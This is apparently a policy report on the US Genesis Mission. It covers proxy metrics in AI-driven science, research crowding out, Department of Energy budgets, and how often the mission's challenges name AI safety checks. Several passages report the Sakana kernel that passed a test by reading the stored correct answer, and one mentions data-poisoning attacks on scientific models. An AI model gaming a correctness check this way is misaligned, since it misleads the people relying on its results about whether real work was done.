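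In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that many of these kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a reported speedup of about 150 times was three times slower. The evaluation code had left the correct answer in memory, so a kernel could pass the correctness check by reading that answer instead of calculating it. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its results, and its researchers later released a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench.

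This closely resembled the bug in the earlier calculation. A kernel that skips the work will run faster than any kernel that does it, so a search that keeps the fastest programs will keep such a kernel as soon as one appears, even if nobody designed the system to cheat. The company's correction depended on outsiders being able to run the code, which would be much harder for a classified project or one that needs a particular supercomputer.

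### A government metric that worked as designed

The Department of Energy has set numerical targets for scientific software before. Its Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, prepared applications for exascale computers. For 11 of these applications, the project used a "figure of merit", a formula for how much scientific work an application did in a given time. The target was for at least half of the 11 to reach at least 50 times a baseline figure from earlier machines.

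For example, the figure of merit for WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, counted the grid cells and simulated particles that the program processed per second, with a weight of 0.1 for cells and 0.9 for particles. On Frontier, the first American exascale computer, WarpX reached about 500 times its baseline. The project as a whole met its target.

The design avoided several of the faults described above. Each team had a fixed baseline, a formula suited to its own field and a demanding scientific problem to run, so it couldn't succeed by speeding up a toy example. A second group of applications had no speed target but had to show they could run a problem previously out of reach. A Genesis team chooses its own measures and has much less time.

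The figure of merit combined the gains from better software with those from a faster computer, so no one could tell from a multiple of 500 how much the programmers had contributed. It also didn't measure whether a simulation matched nature, how many scientists outside the team used the program, or whether anyone built a better accelerator. These omissions were reasonable for a project meant to get software ready for new computers, but they would be more serious for the Genesis Mission, which promises scientific results.

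### When metrics work well

Much of the recent progress in protein science is due to a metric. The CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) competition has run every two years since 1994. The organizers collect protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, teams predict them from the proteins' sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, out of 100, is the average of the percentages of a protein's building blocks that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions.

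DeepMind's median CASP score on the hardest proteins rose from under 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. Its 2020 median across all proteins was 92.4, close to experimental accuracy. Researchers accepted the result quickly, partly because the structures were unpublished, so no team could have memorized them. CASP also allows only a few predictions per protein, and teams don't see their scores until the round is over, so they can't refine their predictions by trial and error against the test.

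Protein structure prediction makes a strong case for fixed public metrics. Without one, researchers would have had to judge each new method by tests that its own developers had chosen. However, the score mainly measures whether a protein's static structure is correct, and is a poor guide to how the protein moves. Blind tests also need a steady supply of new answers. Laboratories produce new protein structures all the time, but finding out which battery lasts twenty years would take too long for a competition held every two years.

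Mathematics has an even stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small, trusted program verifies every logical step. Unless that program has a bug, an invalid proof will fail however many attempts an AI system makes. If the goal is a correct proof, the error in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero, and developers can run as much search as they like.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement may not match what people meant. For convenience, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. If a mathematician asked for a number *x* such that 1 ÷ *x* = 0, ordinary arithmetic would have no answer, but an AI system could prove in Lean that *x* = 0 works. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions carefully, although they can leave checking even a very long proof to the computer. The same kind of check can help with software and chip designs if someone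 can write down exactly what they should do. It is much less useful for showing that a drug is safe, because biology has no complete set of axioms.

### When solving the problem is itself the proxy

A correct proof may still be a proxy for understanding. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

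The argument closely follows Goodhart's original point. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely solve one without it. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can now produce the solution without anyone gaining the insight, and companies often announce results before writing them up properly or crediting earlier work. The signatories worry that mass-produced answers could damage the process that trains mathematicians and generates new questions, but they also say AI could improve real mathematical study, depending on what the people who control it decide. The change has been quick even for Tao, who appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

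The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories by September 16, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from working on problems they never solve. But he describes a spectrum between mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as the way to do it, and those who want understanding and use problems to get there. He thinks it has been good to have both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their motives are wrong. If he is right, some mathematicians see a solved problem as the goal itself rather than a proxy for understanding.

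In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and argues that machine-checked results give them more to build on. This is a good argument that the results are useful, but it leaves open who will develop the next ideas if fewer people learn to do research.

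The other reply, from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames the profession's incentives. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what universities reward. Doğan wanted the medalists to use their influence to change how departments hire and promote. This criticism is the hardest to answer because the declaration proposes no specific new incentives.

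In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) asks what should replace proofs as the proxy and suggests that universities give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they have for proofs of open problems. This would reward something closer to what the signatories care about. But no program can check an explanation as Lean checks a proof, so the new measure would have more error than the old one, and people or AI systems might learn to write explanations that only feel enlightening. A department could guard against this by testing whether readers can use the explanation to solve a problem they haven't seen before.

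How much this matters depends on the challenge. A grid operator can act on a correct blackout warning without understanding the mathematics behind it. The medalists' concern applies more to the Genesis entry on physics, because a system that predicted every measurement of dark matter without helping anyone understand what dark matter is would solve only part of the problem.

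## Which problems lists leave out, and what those problems lose

A problem that officials leave off a challenge list may get none of the money that follows the list. Existing work on it may also shrink because work on listed problems grows, an effect called crowding out.

Suppose an agency spends $60 million a year on batteries, $40 million on soil and nothing on a neglected livestock disease, and then puts batteries on its list. If Congress adds $20 million for batteries, soil research keeps its budget. If Congress adds nothing and the agency moves $20 million from soil to batteries, soil research loses half its budget. The livestock disease gets nothing in either case. Comparing research spending with need would reveal that omission, but detecting the crowding out of soil research requires an estimate of what the agency would have spent without the list.

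### Research effort and need

Health is the easiest field in which to compare research with need, because the World Health Organization measures each disease's estimated harm in disability-adjusted life years. Each one equals a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness.

*Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the health burden of 111 conditions with the number of medical papers on each. Worldwide, conditions with a higher burden had slightly fewer papers, but within individual countries, clinical trials followed the local burden closely. Both can be true because rich countries publish most of the research and have different diseases from poor countries.

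In a made-up example, a rich country and a poor country each divide their papers exactly in proportion to their own burdens, but the rich one publishes nine times as many.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Burden in the rich country | 80 | 20 |
| Burden in the poor country | 80 | 320 |
| Papers from the rich country | 72 | 18 |
| Papers from the poor country | 2 | 8 |
| Share of total burden | 32% | 68% |
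| Share of total papers | 74% | 26% |

Disease B causes two-thirds of the harm and gets about a quarter of the research, although neither country has neglected its own patients. National challenge lists can produce the same gap. The Genesis order requires every challenge to be nationally important, so even a perfect American list could leave out problems that mostly affect people elsewhere.

*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros et al., 2020) found that the imbalance had persisted. It points to three likely causes: rich countries do most health research, companies concentrate on diseases common in rich countries, and papers on those diseases attract more citations. The last cause also affects scientists in poor countries, whose careers may advance more slowly if they study local diseases.

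Disease burden is an imperfect guide to where research money should go. If a vaccine already prevents a disease, money may be better spent on nurses and refrigerators than on research. For other diseases, nobody may yet have a promising research idea. These exceptions could explain a weak link between burden and research. They explain a negative link less convincingly, because the most harmful conditions would generally have to be less promising to study.

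Rice research has a similar problem. In *The relation between research priorities and societal demands*, Ciarli and Ràfols (2019) sorted rice papers from 1983 to 2012 into topics, then compared each country's topics with national data on how people there grew and used rice. Some topics matched local needs well, but overall those needs explained only a limited part of what a country studied. There were important mismatches in research on human consumption and nutrition. This may be because rice is also a standard plant for genetics research, which draws scientists to questions that matter more to geneticists than to people who eat rice.

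### What listing did for neglected diseases

One possible remedy for omission is to add the neglected problem to a list, as the United States did with tropical diseases. A 2007 law named 16 of them and promised a voucher to any company that won US approval for a new drug against one. The voucher gets its holder a faster government review of another drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. Companies can sell vouchers, so a company that develops a drug for poor patients can earn money by selling its voucher to a company with a drug for rich patients.

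The reward was large. In *Drug Development* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that companies had sold 17 of the 31 vouchers awarded by 2019, for roughly $67 million to $350 million each. Those figures also cover two later voucher programs, one for rare childhood diseases and one for threats such as bioterrorism.

The GAO found few studies of the voucher programs, and those it found reported little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said the vouchers were a factor in their decisions, but only one called them pivotal.

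This is partly because the law rewarded approval in the United States, which a company could win with an old drug. Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria treatment already widely used abroad. Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, was not among the original 16 diseases; the Food and Drug Administration added it in 2015. Two years later the agency approved benznidazole for the disease and awarded a voucher, although doctors in Latin America had used the drug since the 1970s. American patients gained an approved treatment, but the voucher had not rewarded the discovery of a new drug. Congress tightened the rules in 2017 to require new clinical evidence.

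A better example is moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that won approval in 2018 after a small nonprofit company took over its development. Investors helped pay for the final work partly because they expected a share of the voucher's value. The drug had been stuck at a late stage for lack of money, the kind of obstacle a prize at the end can remove.

A voucher arrives only after approval, so it does little for a team that needs a laboratory now. Grants for listed challenges come earlier and should be better at starting new work. But changing topic is hard for researchers, and a neglected problem by definition has few people working on or near it. A small grant might therefore attract only people who were already working on the problem.

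### Why AI adds another filter

When officials choose problems for AI, they also have to consider whether a model could learn from the available data. Gil does this explicitly by preferring problems with good scaling laws, a preference that favors fields earlier governments paid to measure. For example, IFP notes that Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold. Protein folding looked like a good problem for AI partly because scientists had spent decades recording the answers in a consistent form.

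Choosing the field with the most data can also put new money where new data would help least. Suppose a diagnostic model's error is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of scans it was trained on. One disease has 200,000 scans and another has 2,000, so all else being equal, the first model makes a tenth as many errors. Labeling 2,000 more scans for the first disease would reduce its model's error by about 0.5%, while labeling 2,000 more for the second would double the dataset and reduce the error by 29%. An official who compared the two models today would probably pick the first disease, even if patients would gain more from work on the second.

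Researchers seem to make similar choices without any list. The best evidence is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), a *Nature* study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans. Evans also worked on the disease study. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI in their research. The model's F1 score against experts' labels was 0.875. If it wrongly flagged as many papers as it missed, about one in eight of the papers it flagged did not use AI, and it missed about one in eight that did.

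Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured this range by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and comparing how widely the points spread. Scientists who built on the same AI work also engaged with one another 22% less. The researchers conclude that work using AI is concentrating in the areas with the most data, and that the tools seem to automate established fields more than they open new ones.

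The career figures may reflect who adopts AI more than what AI does. Well-funded scientists in fast-growing fields were probably more likely to try AI early and publish a lot, so a scientist who adopts AI now should not expect to publish three times as many papers. The narrowing is also fairly small, and its size depends on how the mathematical space represents similarity. Two papers that apply the same method to different diseases might be placed closer together than their subjects warrant. Most of the decades the study covers predate general language models, which can work with messy text and small amounts of data. Those models might weaken the pull toward data-rich topics, though a team that has to show a numerical gain in six months will still find one more easily where data are plentiful.

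If AI makes some problems much easier, scientists should spend more time on them for a while, even if that narrows the range of research. The narrowing becomes a problem when agencies treat the lack of progress on other topics as a sign that those topics are unpromising. IFP advises the Department of Energy to keep funding small, early projects that scientists propose themselves, and fields that lack the data or instruments AI needs. This funding would protect against both the list's omissions and scientists' tendency to choose problems with good data.

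### When attention moves suddenly

The COVID-19 pandemic shows what can happen to other work when a whole research system turns to one problem. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) analyzed 3.6 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Librarians tag these papers with standard subject terms, which let Riccaboni and Verginer compare subjects close to COVID-19 with unrelated ones before and after the outbreak.

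Riccaboni and Verginer found that output on subjects related to COVID-19 rose about 6.5-fold, while output on unrelated subjects fell by 10% to 12%. The fall was 16% to 19% when larger subjects were given more weight, and publications from unrelated clinical trials dropped by 24%. Grants also moved away from subjects far from COVID-19.

Research can be crowded out even when total funding grows. Governments added a great deal of new research money in 2020, but laboratories, trial volunteers and experienced staff were in short supply, and money could not quickly produce more of them. AI researchers who also know nuclear chemistry are similarly scarce, so the Genesis Mission could draw people away from other work even if Congress funded it entirely with new money.

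The pandemic is still an extreme comparison. Lockdowns closed laboratories and hospitals postponed trials, so some unrelated research would have stopped even if no scientist had changed subject. Journals also rushed COVID-19 papers into print, which exaggerates the early shift. No challenge list has had a comparable effect, and the figures are more useful for showing that crowding out happens than for estimating how large it would be for Genesis.

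### The dispute over core grants

Physicists have accused the Department of Energy of paying for Genesis with money that used to support their research. The worry began with the mission. In November 2025, the department created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. Adrian Cho reported in *Science* that observers feared its Office of Science, the largest US funder of the physical sciences, would become the "office of misfit research". A former senior manager there thought the new offices might be mostly for show, but still believed the Office of Science was being marginalized.

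Congress gave the office $8.25 billion for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), $10 million more than the year before, although President Trump had requested a 14% cut. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars and come from the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Program | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | 1,036 | 1,116 | +80 |
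| Materials, chemistry and related sciences | 2,588 | 2,528 | −60 |
| Biology and environment | 870 | 854 | −16 |
| Fusion | 790 | 806 | +16 |
| Particle physics | 1,225 | 1,235 | +11 |
| Nuclear physics | 826 | 866 | +41 |
| Whole office, including smaller programs | 8,240 | 8,250 | +10 |

These figures leave out some one-time money. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, puts the 2026 total at $8.4 billion, including funds that Congress redirected from the 2021 infrastructure law.

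Computing, the program most closely tied to AI, gained the most. The increase for particle physics is misleading because that program absorbed a smaller accelerator program, which had received $27 million in 2025 (Rameika, 2026, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*). Their combined budget fell by about $16 million.

Nuclear physics had its largest budget ever, but most of its research budgets were still likely to fall by a third. *Support for research in nuclear physics*, a letter to Congress from the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics, reported this in March 2026. They warned that the cuts would end funding for more than a third of university research groups. They attributed the cuts to the department's reading of an instruction from Congress to give priority to running facilities, and to the lack of separate money for Genesis.

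The table totals figures from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics FY 2027 Congressional Justification* by type of spending, in millions of dollars, to show where the money went.

| Nuclear physics | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 239.6 | 209.9 | −29.7 |
| Running facilities | 467.9 | 481.4 | +13.5 |
| Equipment projects | 8.1 | 19.9 | +11.7 |
| Building a new collider | 110.0 | 155.0 | +45.0 |
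| Total | 825.6 | 866.1 | +40.5 |

Research funding fell by 12.4%. Research with low-energy beams, which covers the structure of nuclei and the origin of the elements, lost 20%, and theory lost 14%. Heavy-ion research, which recreates the hot matter of the early universe, lost only about 2%. Some reports put the cut in nuclear physics grants at 18%, but neither the department's table nor the physicists' letter supports that figure.

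The first three rows share one appropriation, and collider construction has its own. The shared appropriation fell by only $4.5 million, while facilities and equipment within it gained $25.3 million. Together these two amounts account for the $29.7 million drop in research, to within rounding. So the money cut from research went mostly to running machines and building instruments, as the first of the letter's two reasons would predict. It did not move from nuclear physics to a separate Genesis account.

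Genesis could still have reduced ordinary grants within the research row. If every research budget had fallen by a third, the cut feared in the letter for most of them, ordinary research would have received about $160 million of the $210 million. Possible uses of the other $50 million include small-business awards and shared programs, which total about $10 million according to Stephenson (2026), in *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*, and Genesis awards on nuclear physics topics. The $50 million is an upper estimate based on a forecast, since the letter referred to most budgets, not all, and came six months before the fiscal year ended.

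### How much moved to Genesis

The department has not published how much money moved from core grants to Genesis, but its announcements put some limits on the amount. The December 2025 awards and the main call total about $614 million. IFP reports that most of this came from regular appropriations or from funds that national laboratories can spend at their own discretion. Some came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and its nuclear security agency another $115 million. Even if the department had spent all $265 million on these awards, about $350 million would have had to come from elsewhere.

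That $350 million is not a measure of what other fields lost. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found that the December awards appeared to mix new projects with AI programs the department had already planned, some of which had opened for applications in 2024. Much of that money would have gone to AI even without the Genesis Mission. Stephenson's slides also show that the main call drew on funds from earlier years as well as 2026, and that the Office of Science was one of six offices taking part.

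Some of the money returns to the same fields. According to Rameika, two Genesis challenges include nuclear physics and five include particle physics. A nuclear theorist who lost a grant could apply for a Genesis award, but only for a project that uses AI. A theorist with a good AI idea might get more money than before, but one working on a pencil-and-paper problem would have almost nowhere else to apply, because the department provides more than 95% of American funding for nuclear physics research.

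In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Three days later, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) quoted him as saying that the mission is "limited by funding" and needs more investment from Congress.

His denial and the physicists' complaint may both be accurate, because they depend on what counts as diverting money. Without a separate appropriation, the department could pay for Genesis by replacing an ordinary call with an AI one, and no money would have to move between accounts. A scientist whose grant ended would see little difference between this and a transfer. Genesis probably took some money from ordinary grants, since the department paid for a large new call from a nearly flat budget. But based on the department's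 figures, nuclear physics research would probably have shrunk in 2026 even without Genesis.

The department could test whether Genesis crowded out other grants by comparing reviewers' scores with its decisions on grants that came up for renewal in 2026. If proposals with similar scores did worse in the programs that contributed most to Genesis, crowding out would be the likely explanation.

Congress could reduce the problem by funding Genesis separately. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which lobbies for universities, scientific societies and companies, wants $400 million for AI research but asks that it not come "at the cost of pre-existing long-term research initiatives". The coalition worries about paying for AI with leftover or redirected funds, which may not be available the next year. Its members would benefit from larger budgets for both AI and long-term research, though this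 doesn't make the argument wrong.

Both chambers of Congress have rejected the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for the office of AI and quantum technology. The plan would have taken the money from funds that Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects. A Senate committee's draft bill instead allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices in fiscal year 2027. That cap would also protect other research by limiting how much the three offices could spend on Genesis. By late November 2026, Congress had not agreed on a final bill, and the department was running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

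### Cuts that Genesis did not cause

The most prominent arguments about science funding in 2026 concern cuts that would have been proposed even without Genesis. The administration requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science for fiscal year 2027, a 13% cut. The Energy Sciences Coalition calculates that the office's main research programs would lose $890 million, or 34%.

The biology and environment program would lose the most, 54% of its budget (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The White House says it wants to end what it calls "climate change and Green New Scam research". That political objection to the subject would apply even without the Genesis Mission, so moving the Genesis money back would not rescue climate science.

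The request also shows that being on the list does not protect a field from cuts. Water forecasting is a Genesis challenge, yet the administration wants to cut research on earth and environmental systems from $255 million to $29 million, by the coalition's figures, and close a facility that measures the atmosphere. A forecasting team could keep its AI funding but lose the new observations that would improve its model. The request does include $75 million for a joint program on water and energy security, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would add $100 million, but the program mainly aims to protect the energy supply.

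The administration requested $4.0 billion for the NSF in 2027, down about 55% from $8.8 billion. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, says the Genesis awards are worthwhile but cannot replace what the NSF does. The article also describes a computer science department in North Carolina that began limiting its intake of graduate researchers in 2024 for lack of money, at least a year before Genesis existed.

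Other agencies' pledges to the mission are harder to classify. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the $5 billion for AI in science would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The delay is a serious problem for the scientists waiting for those grants, but it is not evidence that the money went to AI.

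If agencies take the $5 billion from fixed budgets, they will have less for their other work, and the size of the loss will vary by agency. The Defense Department expects to supply more than $1.5 billion over two years, as AIP reported, so close to a third of the total would not come from civilian science. Companies have separately promised about $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support. These contributions don't reduce research budgets, but they can still draw scientists toward problems that suit the companies' products.

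Rising prices are a less visible cause. At 3% inflation, the Office of Science would have needed about $8.49 billion in 2026 to buy what $8.24 billion bought the year before. Its budget was nearly $240 million short, almost as much as the main Genesis call.

### Neglected problems that made the list

A central list can also get scientists to work on problems they tend to avoid, and the Genesis list has two good candidates. One is the cleanup of old nuclear waste, which is dangerous, expensive and unlikely to bring researchers much recognition. Most AI researchers would probably rather work on new materials or dark matter. But if better methods cut the estimated $540 billion cost by 1%, the government would save $5.4 billion, more than 18 times the value of the main call. Scientists working alone have little reason to pursue that saving, because nearly all of it would go to the public.

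The cleanup challenge was funded. It had a topic in the main call, and the department's cleanup office took part. This gave researchers with a suitable method, such as a model that predicts how waste behaves in treatment plants, a new reason to approach the people who run those plants. But the department would be wrong to treat every cleanup award as saving the problem from neglect, since its laboratories already had decades of data and staff working on it. Participation by teams that had never worked on nuclear waste would be better evidence that the challenge made a difference.

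Digitizing eighty years of nuclear records looks even less glamorous, but it could weaken the preference for data-rich problems. Researchers can't train a model on a report in a filing cabinet. Once archivists have scanned and cataloged the report, someone may be able to study how an old material aged or why a test failed without repeating the experiment. Few researchers would choose this work, because preparing a dataset usually gets them less credit than making a discovery with it. Gil told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" is still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI, so the need goes well beyond weapons records.

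The records challenge also shows how easily a neglected problem can lose the attention a list gave it. It had no topic in the main call, and in July the department merged it into a broader entry and dropped its target. The work may continue inside the laboratories, but Congress no longer has a separate entry or a target to ask about. In a program that also designs and maintains weapons, a scanning project could easily be the first to be delayed.

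## Where safety and verification appear in the Genesis Mission

None of the 26 challenges on the Genesis Mission's February 2026 list is about the safety, alignment or assurance of AI systems. But six of them include specific checks on the AI, and the Department of Energy also pays for assurance through its funding call and its shared platform.

### A count of the 26 challenges

The count uses a rule with four levels, and each challenge gets the highest level that its text supports.

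| Level | When a challenge gets it | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The problem to solve is making AI systems safe, secure, aligned or reliable | 0 |
| Named task | The department commits to building or carrying out a specific check, record or limit on the AI, such as red-teaming or audit logs | 6 |
| Passing mention | A word such as "trusted" describes the AI, or the text sets a condition without saying how anyone will meet it | 10 |
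| Absent | None of these appears | 10 |

The safety of a reactor, a weapon or a waste plant doesn't count, because it is a property of the domain and not of the AI. An AI system's ability to work with uncertain data doesn't count either, but an estimate of how uncertain its own outputs are does. A check that the work "could" produce counts only as a passing mention.

The next table gives the words in the Department of Energy list that decided each case, numbered in the order of the list.

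| Challenge | Level | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| 20. Nuclear threat response | Named task | "rigorous red-teaming" |
| 22. Nuclear research facilities | Named task | "approval gates, audit logs" |
| 23. Weapon design and production | Named task | "auditable controls" |
| 24. Proliferation | Named task | "continuous testing and red-teaming" |
| 25. Streamlining nuclear production | Named task | "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs" |
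| 26. Tracing nuclear material | Named task | "calibration and uncertainty quantification" |
| 1. Manufacturing | Passing mention | "human-in-the-loop" |
| 2. Buildings | Passing mention | "validate and accelerate learning" |
| 5. Nuclear energy | Passing mention | "explainable AI solutions" |
| 6. Fusion | Passing mention | "trusted, national-scale AI platform" |
| 7. Nuclear cleanup | Passing mention | "safely and efficiently" |
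| 12. Materials for nuclear deterrence | Passing mention | "without sacrificing safety or oversight" |
| 14. Materials design | Passing mention | "interpretable, trustworthy" |
| 15. Particle accelerators | Passing mention | "robust uncertainty quantification" |
| 18. Electric grid | Passing mention | "validated, deployable AI solutions" |
| 21. Historic nuclear data | Passing mention | "quality assurance processes" |
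| 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16, 17, 19 | Absent | None |

The ten absences are biotechnology, critical minerals, quantum algorithms, quantum devices, microelectronics, data centers, autonomous laboratories, physics, water and underground energy.

Four of the passing mentions could arguably count as named tasks, which would bring the total to ten. In the deterrence materials entry, scientists review the best plutonium purification methods that AI agents invent, but only after the agents have tested them. The materials design entry treats explainability as necessary for its ultimate goal. The accelerator entry mentions better uncertainty estimates as a possible benefit, and the quality checks in the historic data entry may or may not cover the AI's transcription errors. Even if all four are counted, no challenge appears to have AI safety as its subject.

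All six challenges with named tasks belong to the NNSA. A mistake in nuclear weapons work could be catastrophic, and people in classified programs are used to approvals and logs. The format of the entries probably matters too. Seven of the NNSA's eight entries contain a sentence about what the agency "must" build or establish to move faster, and all six named tasks appear in those sentences. The civilian entries have no such sentence, so civilian teams may be planning similar checks but had no obvious place to mention them.

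The autonomous laboratories entry covers AI systems that choose experiments and run them with robots. It promises more data and more repeatable experiments but includes no approval step, operating limit or emergency stop. The department describes the control tools as "non-deterministic", meaning that they may act differently in the same situation. This is the most worrying omission because a wrong instruction to a laboratory robot could start a fire, whereas a wrong forecast of the water supply does no harm until someone acts on it.

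### Safe reactors and safe AI

A reliable AI agent can still help design a dangerous reactor, and an AI monitor can report normal readings during a fault in a well-designed one.

The nuclear energy challenge has "Safer" in its title, but its targets are for schedules and operating costs. Its closest thing to a safety goal is reducing human error, which would make a plant safer only if the AI introduced fewer errors than it prevented.

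The proliferation challenge covers both kinds of safety. Its AI would search satellite images and other data for signs that someone is diverting nuclear material, and the NNSA also commits to red-teaming that AI. None of the 26 challenges includes testing whether a language model would help someone build a weapon.

### When AI shortens the safety check

Two of the nuclear security challenges would use AI to speed up or reduce existing safety checks. The challenge on streamlining production would automate safety analyses and paperwork at high-hazard facilities. The department considers the current rules "mostly well-intended" but too slow for the urgency of weapons production. It also argues that slow, fragmented reviews can compromise safety.

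This argument has some merit, because an engineer who spends two weeks looking for the right requirement in old documents has less time to think about the hazard. The entry also has some of the most explicit safeguards on the list, including tests of the AI's outputs and a record of every search, analysis and decision. Its weakness is that it aims to cut planning and documentation time by more than half but sets no matching limit on the number of hazards the AI may miss.

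The deterrence materials challenge is harder to defend. AI would spot and correct faults during production, which the department expects to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". These tests check that a material meets its requirements before anyone uses it. They would also show whether the AI was right, so fewer tests would mean less evidence of whether it works.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 batches of a material each year, of which 20 are faulty. Testing every batch finds all 20. If the plant tests only the 100 batches that an AI monitor picks out as most suspicious, it finds 18. This cuts testing by 90% but lets two faulty batches through undetected.

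If inspectors also tested 90 of the other 900 batches at random, they would have only a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two faulty batches that year. For a 95% chance, they would have to test about 700, which would cancel most of the saving. A more cautious plan would be to run the AI alongside full testing for several years and reduce the tests only if the AI's record justified it. The department's promise not to sacrifice safety or oversight is compatible with such a plan, but the entry doesn't describe one.

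### What the funding call pays for

The six challenges with named checks had no topic in the department's main call because they are NNSA challenges. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* gives one published amount for NNSA's work, $10 million for a project with Amazon's cloud computing business to validate core AI concepts. The pilot could inform the agency's larger effort, but it isn't specifically about safeguards.

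On the civilian side, most of the safety and verification work is in the call's four cross-cutting topics. Five of the 16 focus areas in those topics are mainly about trust or security, and the Department of Energy assigned all five to its advanced computing program.

| Focus area | What the department wants | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Tools that attack scientific AI models to find weaknesses, then strengthen the models | System assurance |
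| Data provenance | Tools that trace where data came from and detect tampering | System assurance |
| Real-time attack detection | Monitors that notice an attack on a model and limit the damage | Safeguard on the system |
| Trustworthy scientific software | Guarantees of numerical correctness, reproducible results and uncertainty estimates | Result verification |
| Trustworthy mathematical reasoning | Models with provably better mathematical abilities for deriving and checking theories | Result verification |

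The first three make up the cybersecurity topic, which covers deliberate attacks. For example, an attacker might plant false data in a training set so that a model supports a wrong conclusion without anyone noticing. The topic fills a gap, because scientific models are attractive targets and conventional security software would not detect this kind of attack.

Many AI failures involve no attacker. For example, one program from Sakana AI's system passed a test by reading the correct answer from memory. A tool that looks for poisoned data would not catch this, and a tool that checks numerical results might also miss it because the answer was correct. Preventing such behavior is a problem for alignment research, which none of the five focus areas covers.

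The July awards follow a similar pattern, with at least ten of the 278 titles in the Department of Energy's (2026) list of winners mainly about protecting AI-run research, tracing its data or assuring its results. One is PARSE, a project led by Marwan Krunz on resistance to attack. The University of Arizona's *Department of Energy selects 5 U of A research projects* describes it as a set of physics-informed AI tools for protecting research in fields from fusion to climate science. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte leads CASCADE, on "composable assurance" for scientific computing, and Argonne leads SPOTTER-AI, on tracing threats through a workflow.

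If all ten are small Phase I awards, they total $5 million to $7.5 million, or roughly 2% of the call's expected budget. Even so, the cybersecurity topic was not obviously neglected, because an even split of the 278 awards among 21 topics would give each topic about 13.

The gap is much wider among the large awards. The 12 Phase II projects that the Department of Energy announced in October average $13.25 million, more than the ten assurance projects combined. At least nine of the 12 address scientific or engineering problems such as fusion, enzymes and quantum error correction, and none of those nine has AI assurance as its stated aim.

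Project titles are an imperfect guide to what the projects do. A University of Nevada, Reno project has "Safety Case Development" in its title, but the phrase refers to domain safety, since the project's AI agents would help license nuclear waste repositories. A fusion team whose project title doesn't mention safety may still test its model very carefully.

The SAFE-BOLT award, at the University of Texas at Austin, is about "safety-assured" robots that use two arms to handle laboratory tools. The challenge list should have included a safeguard of this kind in its autonomous laboratories entry, and the award partly makes up for that omission.

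### Safety on the shared platform

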